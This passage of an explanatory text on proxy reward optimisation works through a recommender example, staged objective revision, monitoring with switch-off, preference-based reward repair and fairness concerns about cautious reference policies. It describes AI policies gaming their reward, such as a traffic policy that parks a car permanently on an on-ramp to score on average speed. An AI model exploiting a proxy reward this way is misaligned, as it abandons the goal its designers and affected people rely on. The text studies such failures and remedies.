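The recommender with four attributes shows why levelling off the proxy is not enough. Suppose its proxy, revenue plus engagement quality ($A + B$), stops rising at 10. The system could stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, or at (10, 0, 0, 0), where utility is only 10. Both states earn the same reward, so the designer needs a way to break ties. Choosing the state closest to the starting point, (1, 1, 7, 7), gives (5, 5, 5, 5). Drawing from the reference policy's own options gives a quantilizer. The result also depends on where the proxy levels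 off. If it stopped rising at 14, the state closest to the start would be (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is back to its starting level of 16.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested a fixed-weight reward that fell as the squared distance from each target grew. It did worse than the two methods that adjusted their weights during training.

### Changing the objective along the way

So far the objective has stayed fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the recommender to show what a designer can achieve by revising it.

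Their first remedy is to hold every attribute the proxy leaves out at its current value. Any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true utility, but no gain is possible from (1, 1, 7, 7). Diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resource there, which leaves 2 for the squares of revenue and quality, and (1, 1) is already the best use of them.

The second remedy combines freezing with revision. At each stage the designer compares the attributes' sensitivities, the utility each would add per unit of resource. In this example an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so it is 1/2 for $A$ and $B$ and 1/14 for $C$ and $D$. The designer tells the system to optimise one of the most sensitive attributes together with one of the least sensitive, and to keep the other two fixed.

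| Stage | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After optimising $A$ and $C$ | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After optimising $B$ and $D$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The system reaches the best possible state even though it never optimises more than two attributes at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in general if, as an attribute grows, each extra unit adds no more value than the last and requires no fewer resources.

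The proof assumes that the people involved know how sensitive every attribute is at every stage, including community well-being, which is hard to measure. It also assumes that they give the two chosen attributes the right relative weights and that the system can hold the others constant. Knowing which attribute matters most at the moment is difficult, though easier than writing down a complete welfare function.

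A third remedy does not freeze any attributes. The designer includes the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and monitors the system. As long as the system doesn't waste resources, true utility is certain to rise at first, and the designer switches the system off or changes the proxy before the rise ends. In the example, this means optimising $A$ and $B$ and stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5). If the system reaches (7, 7, 1, 1) before anyone checks, the whole gain is lost. The remedy therefore works only if the world changes slowly compared with how fast people can react. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

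Real institutions are often slow to revise their objectives. The United Kingdom's liver scheme took four and a half years to correct a score that rarely directed livers to cancer patients. Revision also requires that nobody has an interest in blocking it. Facebook's management had such an interest when a fix might lower the company's score for interactions.

People can sometimes supply corrections without knowing any sensitivities. Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from October 2025, keeps the designers' reward and adds a correction learned from people's choices between pairs of runs. Suppose a traffic policy trained on average speed parks a car on the on-ramp permanently. People who compare that run with one in which the car merges will choose the merge, and the correction then lowers the reward for standing still on a ramp while leaving the rest of the reward unchanged. The method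 is attractive when the original reward is right nearly everywhere, because people have to judge only the places where it goes wrong. But they can correct only harm that they notice, and a run that shows clinic appointments won't show them that a patient has stopped getting home visits.

### Whether caution protects injustice

Most of these remedies treat the reference policy or the starting point as safe. But existing arrangements can be unjust, and a penalty for departing from them helps preserve the injustice.

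In the American care programme, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the score would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. If the existing allocation is the reference policy and only this share changes, the correction has a chi-squared divergence of 0.57, while excluding Black patients altogether has a divergence of only 0.22. The penalty would therefore be larger for repairing the injustice than for making it total. The definition of a hackable proxy has the same limitation, since a policy passes if it does at least as well as the reference, even when the reference is unjust.

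One reply is that the reference policy can differ from the status quo. In the epidemic task, the reference policy imitated a mixture of realistic and hand-written policies. A health system could likewise use the corrected allocation as its reference and penalise departures from it. People would then have to argue about the reference policy, which is better than arguing about the size of a penalty.

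Better measurement also helps, because the penalty depends on how far the designer can trust the proxy. Raising the proxy's correlation with the true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the penalty by nearly two thirds. A score based on a direct measure of illness could therefore justify a much larger change in policy than one based on medical bills could. Trials of unfamiliar policies have a similar effect, since a proxy that has stayed accurate under many policies is more reliable than one tested only under the current policy.

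The objection that caution forgoes large gains is harder to answer in full. In the epidemic task, the best cautious policy achieved only about a fifth of the gain from training on the true reward. However, a designer with only the proxy couldn't train on the true reward, and training on the proxy without a penalty did far worse than the reference policy. The choice was therefore between a small gain and a large loss, which supports using the penalty when designers don't know which way the proxy is wrong. When they do know, as with the medical bills, it is better to change the objective.
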